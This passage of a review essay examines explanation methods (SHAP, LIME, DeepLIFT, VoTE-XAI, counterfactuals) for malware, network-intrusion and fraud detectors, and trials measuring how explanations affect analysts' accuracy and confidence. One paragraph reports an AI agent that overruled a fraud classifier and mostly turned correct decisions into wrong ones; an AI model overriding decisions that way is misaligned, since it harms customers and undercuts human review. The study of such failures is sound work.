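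Even a faithful attribution chart is only as informative as its features. In the Android detector that Warnecke and colleagues examined, the permission to send text messages consistently received high attribution, and one common family of malware made money by secretly texting premium numbers. An analyst who sees that permission highlighted for a flagged wallpaper app can check whether the app does the same. By contrast, high entropy in a Windows program suggests only that someone packed it, which makers of legitimate software also do.

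## Attributions and counterfactuals for network intrusion alerts

A network intrusion classifier usually uses summary statistics about a connection rather than the data the two computers sent each other. Software first reduces the connection to a "flow", a row of statistics such as its duration, the packets and bytes sent each way, packet sizes, and counts of the control flags that open and close a connection. An explanation of an alert typically lists how much each statistic contributed to it. As in the malware tables, many columns depend on one another, which is a problem for SHAP. But network protocols determine which combinations of values are possible, so a tester can write down the rules and check explanations against them.

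### The benchmark problem

Most research uses a few public collections of network flows. Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, use two of the best known, NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up set of records derived from a 1998 DARPA exercise. CICIDS2017 contains about three million flows, including 14 kinds of attack, recorded over five days by the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Alzubi and Stahl deleted addresses and port numbers before training because a classifier can learn details specific to one dataset, such as the addresses that attackers' machines may keep throughout a staged exercise.

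Other shortcuts are harder to remove. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of CICIDS2017 that found labelling errors which made some attacks identifiable from a single feature, such as a duration of zero. They also trained classifiers on the dataset with two attack types left out, and none of the classifiers detected any of the 159 flows of those types. Yet SHAP ranked the features in much the same order across five splits of the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.91, so stable attributions are not evidence that a classifier will recognise a new attack.

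### An alert from Tallinn

Many organisations detect intrusions with signatures written by people, and get far more alerts than they can investigate. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 days of such alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology, where people had labelled groups of alerts "important" or "irrelevant". A neural network trained to predict these labels made only 15 mistakes on a test set of 4,000 cases, half of them labelled important.

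Each row describes a group of alerts. It includes the number of the signature that fired, how often that signature fires per day, the ports involved, and scores for how closely the group resembles others. The SCAS column records how a separate clustering program classified the group, with 1 for unusual and 0 for ordinary.

For one important alert, the network gave a probability of 100%. LIME and SHAP explained it as follows:

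| Method | Reasons for "important" | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Signature similarity of 0.01 or less; signature's matches per day; SCAS | Similarity of external port; similarity of requested server name |
| SHAP | Internal port; signature similarity; external port; signature number | Similarity of web status code |

Low signature similarity is the only reason in both lists, and it makes sense. It means hardly any other alerts in the same cluster came from this signature. SCAS is less helpful, because an analyst would still need to find out why the clustering program labeled the group unusual.

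The SHAP chart also starts from a score of 0.025, which Kalakoti and colleagues describe as the average prediction. Half of the alerts were important, so the average should be close to 0.5. SHAP probably compared this alert with a background sample of mostly irrelevant alerts, but the analyst cannot tell this from the chart.

Kalakoti and colleagues then scored four methods on 2,000 alerts. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back to the features. To measure faithfulness, they replaced random sets of features $B$ with baseline values and calculated the correlation

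$$\mathrm{corr}_B\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_B)\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the credit for feature $i$ and $x_B$ is the alert after the replacement. If the credits are faithful, sets with more credit should cause larger drops in the score.

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Share of analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
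| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 34% |

Instability is the largest change in the explanation among very similar alerts with the same prediction. Complexity is the entropy of the credit assigned to the features. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, DeepLIFT's 2.26 corresponds to credit spread evenly over about ten features, and LIME's 3.03 to about 21.

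DeepLIFT was the best choice for this network. Integrated gradients, which Warnecke and colleagues had recommended after testing it on malware and other security models, came last in faithfulness. Its score also varied widely (standard deviation 0.38), so for many alerts its attributions probably had no relation to what the network used. A SOC would have to repeat the comparison on its own model.

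The last column compares the explanations with five features that the university's analysts considered important. Kalakoti and colleagues treat agreement with this list as validation, but agreement measures how plausible the explanations are to analysts rather than how faithful they are to the model.

### Explanations that ignore protocol rules

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) bases an audit on four kinds of rule. The altered flows in the last column are invented examples of what LIME or SHAP might submit to a classifier.

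| Kind of rule | Example | Altered flow that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Packet counts cannot be negative | −3 packets |
| Order | The average packet cannot be larger than the largest | Average 900 bytes, largest 600 |
| Gate | Only flows that use the TCP protocol have TCP flags | A UDP flow with two TCP flags |
| Derived | The range of packet sizes is the largest minus the smallest | Largest 600, smallest 40, range 500 |

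Suppose two classifiers give the same score to every possible flow but different scores to UDP flows with TCP flags. They would raise exactly the same alerts on a real network. SHAP could still explain those alerts differently, because it can copy the flags from a TCP flow into a UDP flow and score the mixture. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if a method only submits flows that obey the rules. With the same random draws, it must then return the same explanation for both classifiers. (Methods that use gradients or internal activations need these to match as well.)

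They also define a leakage probability, the chance that a method submits at least one rule-breaking flow while it explains an alert:

$$\Lambda=\Pr\bigl[\text{at least one submitted flow lies outside } \mathcal V\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of flows that obey the rules. Estimating $\Lambda$ requires a log of every flow submitted, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that to future work. So the audit shows how rule-breaking can distort an attribution, but doesn't measure how often ordinary attributions break the rules.

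They did measure how much the results change when a method takes the rules into account. They compared standard and "protocol-aware" versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on NSL-KDD, CICIDS2017 and two similar datasets, using a neural network and two kinds of tree-based classifier. Protocol-aware LIME draws discrete values from training flows that share a protocol, then repairs any broken rules before it submits the flow to the model. The other protocol-aware versions offer weaker protection. For tree-based classifiers, for example, protocol-aware SHAP changes only the background data.

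Standard LIME picked the same top features on every run in six of the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. With the protocol-aware version, the average overlap between runs in those six fell to 0.575, which would mean three or four shared features in a list of five. The perfect repeatability depended on how standard LIME generated its altered flows, so it would have misled an analyst who took it as a sign of reliability.

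The change also switched the sign of LIME's faithfulness scores in five of the twelve combinations. For the neural network, the average score fell from 0.28 to −0.07. It is unclear whether respecting the rules made LIME worse, because the test replaces features with their average values, which can itself produce impossible flows. A fairer test would repair those flows too. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also changed LIME's sampling when they added the repair step, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

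The protocol-aware versions did better on some measures. When the experimenters altered a flow to fool the classifier, protocol-aware LIME ranked an altered feature first 15% of the time, compared with 6% for standard LIME. Protocol-aware explanations also agreed more with one another: their average rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.22 for the standard versions. But 0.37 is still low, and an analyst comparing two explanations of the same alert would often see quite different reasons.

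### Explanations that guarantee the verdict

LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature contributed. A logic-based explanation instead lists feature values that are enough, on their own, to force the classifier's verdict. If the flow has values $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and the verdict is $d$, a set of features $E$ is sufficient when

$$\bigwedge_{i\in E}(x_i=c_i)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=d$$

for any values of the features outside $E$. The explanation is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

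*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a program Nadjm-Tehrani helped develop for tree-based classifiers. VoTE-XAI starts with every feature in the explanation and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whole ranges of values at once to see whether the removed features could change the classifier's verdict. If they could, it puts the most recently removed feature back.

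A classifier might flag a flow if A is true and at least one of B and C is true. For a flow where all three are true, a logic-based method gives two minimal explanations, {A, B} and {A, C}. With an all-false baseline, SHAP gives A a credit of 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. Both accounts are correct. SHAP shows that A matters most, and the logic-based explanations show which combinations are enough to trigger the flag.

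Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explained 268 correctly flagged attacks from three collections of 5G mobile network traffic.

| Collection | Features available | Features with positive SHAP credit | Features in one VoTE-XAI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The comparison somewhat favors VoTE-XAI because it counts every positive SHAP credit, however small, while a real chart would show only the largest. VoTE-XAI was also faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per 5G-NIDD alert, compared with 0.032 for SHAP. Finding every minimal explanation took much longer, up to nine seconds for a 5G-NIDD alert and about 17 hours for a single type of attack in MSA.

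All of SHAP's top-ranked features appeared in VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations, but SHAP gave almost no credit to several features that appeared there often. The most important of these for security is probably the time a server takes to answer a request to open a connection. In a SYN flood, an attacker sends masses of these requests to overwhelm the server, and researchers recognise the timing of the replies as a sign of such abuse. This response time appeared in at least 86% of the minimal explanations for SYN floods, but its average SHAP credit was close to zero. For one type of port scan, SHAP gave zero credit to the total number of bytes and to a header value in the replies, although each appeared in more than 90% of the minimal explanations.

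These omissions do not prove that SHAP was wrong about the classifier, because SHAP averages over typical traffic, whereas a guarantee has to hold for every possible value. If a field almost never varies, SHAP will assign it almost no importance, but VoTE-XAI must include it if some rare value could change the classifier's output.

This can produce odd reasons. A feature that marks ping requests appeared in 92% of the explanations for slow-rate denial-of-service attacks, and Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani call it a critical indicator of these attacks. But the attacks target applications such as web servers and do not use pings, so the reason probably means only that the flow was not a ping. It may be necessary for the guarantee, but an analyst learns little from it.

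The guarantee also covers flows that cannot occur. In 5G-NIDD, one feature is defined as 255 minus another, but the definition of sufficiency lets the first vary while the second stays fixed. VoTE-XAI may therefore include a feature in an explanation only to rule out impossible traffic.

Both methods also gave great weight to `Seq`, the sequence number of the flow. It had the highest SHAP credit across the attack types in 5G-NIDD and appeared in nearly every minimal explanation. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani interpret this as a sign that `Seq` is relevant to malicious activity. To me it looks more like a shortcut, because the number could reveal which session a flow came from if the testers launched each attack in a separate session. The explanations would then be faithful to the classifier, and very useful because they would give a reason to retrain it without `Seq`.

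Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also reviewed all 37 false alarms in 5G-NIDD. The explanations consisted mostly of features describing the size and shape of the traffic, and those from VoTE-XAI lacked the connection-timing and routing features that often appeared for real attacks. Analysts need differences like this to recognize false alarms, but this one comes from only 37 cases that the researchers already knew to be false. The classifier wrongly flagged just 0.04% of the 95,833 harmless flows. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, though, about four flags in five would still be false, so analysts could often use the difference if it held up.

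### The smallest change that clears an alert

A counterfactual explanation of an alert describes a similar flow that the classifier would have let through. For network traffic, the search needs an extra condition:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad f(x')<\tau\quad\text{and}\quad x'\in\mathcal V$$

The flow $x'$ must be as close as possible to the original $x$, have a score below the alert threshold $\tau$, and obey the protocol rules.

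An invented example shows why the last condition matters. A classifier looks for stolen data and flags any flow that lasts more than 30 seconds and sends more than 10,000 bytes per second. It flagged a flow that sent 900,000 bytes in 60 seconds. Each of the four changes below would clear the alert on its own. The last column is the sum of the percentage changes in the three features.

| Change | Bytes | Seconds | Bytes per second | Possible? | Total change |
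|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flagged) | 900,000 | 60 | 15,000 | Yes | – |
| Lower the rate only | 900,000 | 60 | 10,000 | No | 33% |
| Send less data | 600,000 | 60 | 10,000 | Yes | 67% |
| Take longer | 900,000 | 90 | 10,000 | Yes | 83% |
| Finish sooner | 900,000 | 30 | 30,000 | Yes | 150% |

A search without the rules would choose the first change because it is the smallest, even though 60 seconds at 10,000 bytes per second comes to 600,000 bytes, not 900,000. If a program corrects this mismatch by recalculating the rate, the rate returns to 15,000 bytes per second and triggers the alert again.

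A flow can satisfy the arithmetic constraints and still be impossible. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between flows that obey the declared rules, flows that resemble real data, and flows that some sequence of packets could produce. Only the last kind could occur on a network. Even a possible flow may require a change that the sender can influence only indirectly, such as a shorter reply from the server.

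In one of the last two rows, the flow would have looked harmless if it had lasted longer, and in the other, if it had been shorter. Both are correct because the classifier raises an alert only when two conditions are met, and either change makes one of them fail. An analyst who saw only one row could easily conclude that the classifier treats short transfers, or long ones, as suspicious. Showing several counterfactuals avoids this but takes longer to read, and their order still depends on the distance measure.

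A thief could also use those two rows to avoid detection by spreading the transfer over 90 seconds or sending the data in bursts of 30 seconds. Together the rows reveal both of the classifier's thresholds. A SOC should therefore protect its counterfactuals about as carefully as its detection rules, and be wary of including them in reports that go outside the team. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that defenders could also use counterfactuals to predict how an attacker would evade detection.

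Neither of the two studies measured how often counterfactuals for network alerts are valid. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani left counterfactuals out of their comparison because they are not attributions, and the protocol audit covered only attributions. But El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran a closely related experiment, using two standard attacks that alter a flow's features until the classifier gets it wrong. They then corrected any violations of protocol rules and checked whether the flow was still misclassified. At a medium attack strength, the corrections reduced the success rate from 64% to 52% for the simpler attack and from 75% to 59% for the stronger one.

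Repairing the flows to obey the declared rules cancelled about a fifth of the successful evasions, but nobody checked whether real packets could produce the repaired flows. Counterfactuals from a search that ignores protocol rules might fail at a similar rate, although the attacks, unlike counterfactual searches, did not look for the smallest change. A direct test would generate counterfactuals for a sample of alerts, recreate them as traffic, and count how many still cleared the alert.

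### Readable reasons for wrong verdicts

Alzubi and Stahl applied LIME to a classifier trained to correct an earlier detector's mistakes. When the classifier correctly identified attacks such as password guessing, LIME highlighted sensible features, including packet lengths. But LIME also produced readable explanations when the classifier wrongly labelled attacks as harmless, so a clear list of meaningful features did not show that a classification was correct.

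Alzubi and Stahl argue that this is an advantage, because the explanations show which features pushed the classifier towards the wrong class and so help developers debug it and find systematic weaknesses. That is reasonable for developers, who know which verdicts were wrong. Analysts don't know this, and they would not normally see these explanations, because an attack labelled harmless raises no alert.

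Bouke and colleagues write that rule-based explanations raised the rate at which analysts validated alerts from 61% to 94%, citing a 2021 paper. That paper contains neither figure and reports no experiment with analysts. It describes training a decision tree on an old benchmark, extracting if-then rules from it, and comparing the tree's accuracy with that of two other classifiers. Unless another source for the figures turns up, they are not evidence that explanations help analysts.

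In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh had nine domain experts evaluate their classifier, which was over 99% accurate and came with LIME explanations. The experts' views varied, and the study concluded that the explanations needed to become more reliable and trustworthy. The evaluation collected the experts' opinions of the explanations but did not measure how many alerts they judged correctly.

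## Trials with professional fraud analysts

Researchers in payment fraud have measured whether explanations help people judge flags correctly, which the intrusion studies left out. In three linked trials, first published in 2021, 2022 and 2026, people reviewed cases with known outcomes, some with explanations and some without.

Payment fraud resembles malware and network intrusion in that fraudsters adapt to defences and real cases are rare. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for "money mules", people whose accounts pass on stolen money. Mules often behave like ordinary customers at first. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100 of them.

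Fraud review differs from intelligence work in other ways. A fraud analyst spends about a minute on a case, with most of the evidence on one screen, while an intelligence analyst may spend weeks on sources that contradict each other. A retailer usually learns that it missed a fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, and it can calculate what each mistake costs. An intelligence analyst may never learn that a dismissed flag pointed to a real threat, and nobody can say how many wasted investigations equal one missed attack. The trial results therefore apply more to the first quick look at a queue of flags than to a finished assessment.

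### A queue that was half fraud

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with an online retailer that uses a set of decision trees to give each order a fraud score. Analysts decide on the orders with middling scores, where the model is least certain. Three of these analysts reviewed 1,300 orders in three stages. They saw only the order details for the first 200, the details and the score for the next 200, and the details, score and an explanation for the last 900.

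LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each produced explanations for 300 orders. TreeInterpreter, an older method, follows an order's path through each tree and credits each feature with the score changes at the splits that use it. Every explanation listed six features in the same format, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it.

| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest orders rejected | Seconds per order |
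|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Half of the orders were fraudulent, and analysts who saw the model's score without explanations were about as accurate as random guessing. Explanations improved their accuracy, but they were still less accurate than when they worked without the model. The score mainly helped them work faster.

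Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any explanation and the score alone, even though they accepted a fairly lenient 10% chance of a false positive. They designed the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the largest gap was about nine. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit of that size, or shown a gap that large by chance.

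The explanations differed greatly. For the same order, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their features, or between one and two out of six. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features in total, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. Yet accuracy with the three methods differed by only about three points. Perhaps the content of the explanations hardly mattered, but the trial had no placebo explanations to test this.

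The mix of orders was also unrealistic. The analysts' normal queue is about 15% fraud, so approving most orders is usually sensible. They approved most orders in the experiment too, and missed at least 64% of the fraud at every stage.

### Counting the money

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts, but with new orders and a more realistic design. They kept fraud at its usual 15% of the queue and let analysts escalate suspicious orders to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also raised the number of orders per condition to 500 and asked about confidence in every condition, to compare answers with and without explanations.

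The trial also included two placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

The main measure was now money. Simple accuracy treats a $10 mistake like a $1,000 one, and a blocked customer like a successful thief. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the costs they chose, it comes to

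$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}+3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{honest}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the value of the honest orders the analyst rejected, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of the fraudulent orders the analyst approved, and $V_{\text{honest}}$ is the value of all honest orders.

The 4 in the denominator is the sum of 1 for the value of each honest order and 3 for the customer's future purchases, which are valued at three times the order. A rejected customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the order and a 10% chance of never returning, so the expected loss is $0.5+0.1\times3=0.8$ times the order's value. An approved fraud costs three times its value because the retailer has to refund the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a fee, and lax checks may attract more fraudsters.

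Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and wrongly rejects 10 honest orders and approves 8 fraudulent ones. The analyst is right 82% of the time, and the regret is

$$\frac{0.8\times1{,}000+3\times800}{4\times8{,}500}\approx9.4\%$$

Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, but their regret would be 13.2%. An analyst who is less accurate but has lower regret is worth more to the retailer.

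| What analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
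| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, but did not significantly reduce the regret. Explanations did not significantly improve on the score in any measure of correctness. SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14, and both differences were significant.

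Part of the slowdown comes from the way Amarasinghe and colleagues counted time. They added 600 seconds for each escalated order to cover the senior analyst's work. Analysts escalated one percentage point more orders with SHAP than with the score alone, a difference of five orders out of 500 that adds six seconds to the average. Without the added time, analysts spent about 38 seconds per order with the score alone, 48 with SHAP, 42 with LIME and 49 with random features. Much of the remaining slowdown may therefore come from reading any list of six items.

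The order of the conditions also complicates the comparison. Analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations and the placebos last, so they had time to learn to ignore unhelpful lists. They also approved more orders in the later conditions, which may be why they caught less fraud with explanations than with the score alone. Consistent with this, they caught no more fraud with the placebos than with the real explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the drop could also be due to chance.

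Even the score had opposite effects in the two trials, lowering accuracy in the first and raising it in the second. The share of fraud in the sample may have contributed to this reversal, and an experiment with an unrealistic share could produce misleading results.

Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast their result with the earlier trial, which they say found that explanations produced a statistically significant rise in accuracy. But the 2021 paper on that trial describes the rise over the score alone as not significant. The two trials' results on the value of explanations therefore differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, although the later trial is much better evidence.

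### Surer, but no more often right

After each decision, analysts rated their confidence from 1 ("not confident") to 5 ("I'm sure"). They were "sure" of 12% of their decisions with the details only and 24% with the score. With the explanations from SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, the share was more than ten percentage points higher than with the score alone.

The placebos did not raise analysts' confidence, which stayed close to its level with the score alone. Analysts who saw the placebos also rated the information available to them much lower than analysts with no explanation did, although both groups had the same order details and score. They evidently read the lists and noticed when the reasons made no sense. Plausible reasons made analysts more confident, but their decisions were about as good when they saw the placebos.

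In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, the kind of track record that the attribution chart for the suspected smuggling ship lacked. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to direct them to the relevant details.

The analysts also said they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which the short experiment did not provide. With feedback, they might have learned when to trust an explanation.

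### Eight kinds of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published the third trial in April 2026. To test whether the choice of SHAP variant matters to its users, they kept the screen the same and changed only how SHAP filled in missing features. Each chart showed the four features with the largest credits and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high".

The trial collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts. Only one of its five datasets covered payment fraud. The others covered health risks in pregnancy, income and two kinds of credit. The main analysis pooled all five, so its results are better evidence about risk scores in general than about fraud analysts.

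The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies those odds. For example, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises a 50% chance to about 61%.

| Values that SHAP uses for missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
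| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Taken together from another case (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each drawn separately (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Typical of similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered cases with a different output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with a chosen range of outputs (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

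The accuracy and confidence columns compare each variant with no explanation, and the clarity column compares it with the average explanation. No variant reliably changed accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, by factors of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58, and a fourth, at 1.30, was borderline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, which is a little too strong because the factors also included 1.02 and 1.11.

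The accuracy results make a large benefit from explanations unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. For conditional SHAP, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If a participant would be right 75% of the time without an explanation, the true figure with one could be anywhere from 67% to 81%. A SOC might care a great deal about a difference of six points.

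Conditional SHAP produced the largest rise in confidence. It is also the version that can credit features the model never reads, as in the packed file example. The study doesn't show that this caused the rise, but a chart can evidently make people more confident even when it isn't limited to features the model used.

Many of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Its co-founder and chief science officer, Pedro Bizarro, co-wrote all three papers. The company would presumably prefer to find that explanations work, so its interests are unlikely to explain the disappointing results. Those interests could have influenced the finding that fraud scores save time, because Feedzai sells such scores.

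### When offline scores and people disagree

Trials with analysts are slow and expensive, so developers usually use offline measures, which need only the model and some data, to choose an explanation method. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several such measures, including deletion and insertion tests for faithfulness, and sparsity (how much the credit is concentrated on a few features). They then checked whether explanations with better scores seemed clearer to participants or made them more confident.

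The methods that scored best on the metrics did not produce the explanations that participants found clearest. Filling in missing features with zero gave the best results in the deletion test, but participants found these explanations the least clear. The filtered conditional variant scored best on sparsity and in the insertion test, which adds features back in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. Participants found that variant confusing too. The clearest explanations came from drawing each missing value separately, which ignores all dependencies between features and so easily produces impossible cases.

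Analysts tended to be less confident in cases with sparser explanations. This casts some doubt on the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to understand. A person who sees only one large bar might wonder about everything else in the case.

Faithfulness tests can still be useful, but a good deletion score does not show that analysts will understand or benefit from the explanation. A gap between these scores and people's impressions is unsurprising given Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. The trial found no clear accuracy gains that offline scores could have predicted, so it could only compare the scores with those impressions.

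Simulated users are another cheap substitute for professional analysts. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared simulated studies with the findings of Amarasinghe and colleagues. It used their trial rather than the 2021 one because its design was closer to the real task. Half the queue in the 2021 trial was fraud, and a simulation checked against that trial would have had to reproduce the effects of that proportion.

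Expert ratings are also an unreliable substitute for measuring decisions. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) reports a study in which 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared two kinds of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency activity. They preferred explanations that traced a path between transactions to plain lists of features, and rated them higher on every measure. The paper concludes that these explanations are ready for audits and for work with human investigators. But the fraud analysts also gave higher ratings when they saw explanations, and their decisions did not improve. Path-based explanations may well be better, but showing that would require counting correct decisions.

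### Confidence and overreliance

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. This pattern is a good warning sign, because people who feel surer are less likely to look for more evidence or ask a colleague. But it doesn't measure overreliance, the share of the model's errors that people follow.

Participants rated confidence in their own decisions, not in the model. Someone who rejects the model's advice and feels sure about it also adds to the rise in confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident before they saw an AI's answer were less likely to switch to it when it contradicted theirs. Confidence can therefore protect people from a model's errors as well as expose them to them, depending on where it comes from. (In the same experiment,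 accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stood at 48.8% after they saw an explanation, although their confidence had increased.)

Unchanged accuracy can also conceal a change in overreliance. Suppose a model is right about 80 cases and wrong about 20:

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that the analyst follows | 70 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
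| Wrong outputs that the analyst follows | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 50% | 75% |

With the explanation, the analyst follows five more correct outputs and five more wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 80%, but overreliance rises from 50% to 75%. Another analyst might make the same decisions with and without the explanation but feel more confident in them, in which case overreliance would not change. The pooled accuracy and confidence figures from the 2026 trial are compatible with either pattern.

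The trial strongly suggests that people followed the model's errors. When the model's score was further from the truth, participants were much less likely to be right. The odds ratio was 0.19 for each unit of error on the trial's scale, by far the largest effect on accuracy in the analysis. At that ratio, one more unit of error would lower an 80% chance of a correct decision to about 43%.

People might have been wrong on these cases because they trusted the score or because the cases themselves were misleading. For example, a classifier and a person could both misjudge an honest customer who orders an expensive phone to a new address late at night. Telling these explanations apart would require other participants to judge the same cases without the score. If they did much better, trust in the score would explain the errors.

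Even that would only measure reliance on the score. To find out whether explanations make overreliance worse, the researchers would have to compare the effect of the model's errors with and without an explanation. They did not report this comparison, but they released all 3,735 reviews, so others could attempt it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, led by the US Army Research Laboratory, that measured reliance on AI directly. The 320 participants, recruited online, predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This roughly matches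 the pattern in the table, although the participants were not analysts.

### Where an explanation might add something

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and found that all three kinds of explanation it examined reliably helped. The paper attributes most of the potential benefit to information that is already in the case but that people don't use on their own.

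Prior knowledge may explain the difference. Most people have no practice in spotting fake reviews, so an explanation can point them to wording they would have overlooked. Professional fraud analysts already know which details of an order to check, so a list of six familiar features adds little. If so, explanations should help new analysts more than experienced ones, or help experts with an unfamiliar type of fraud, but three analysts are too few to test that.

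*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that gathers evidence about a transaction on its own, writes a rationale and can overrule the classifier. In most cases where the two disagreed, the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. The paper suggests letting such an agent collect evidence and prepare a record for review, with fixed rules to limit what it can decide.

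Because SHAP charts can slow down triage, OCBC uses a language model in its daily work to turn the ten largest SHAP values for each alert into a short text. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% under the old fixed rules to 89%. Analysts also said the texts made triage less demanding. But the bank introduced a new classifier along with the texts, so the rise doesn't show that the texts helped.

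The measure is also weak because an alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, and the analyst has already read the explanation by then. An explanation that persuaded analysts to confirm innocent customers as mules would raise the success rate. The bank also feeds confirmed cases back into the training data, so the classifier could learn to repeat those mistakes. A second investigator could guard against this by judging a random sample of alerts without seeing the score or the explanation.

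## Explaining who wrote an anonymous text

In late 2022 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a programme called HIATUS to develop software that identifies who wrote an anonymous text. The call for proposals, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), lists uses such as countering malicious information campaigns, fighting human trafficking and finding counterintelligence risks. When such software names a person, an analyst often has little besides the writing itself to check the result against.

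### What IARPA asked for

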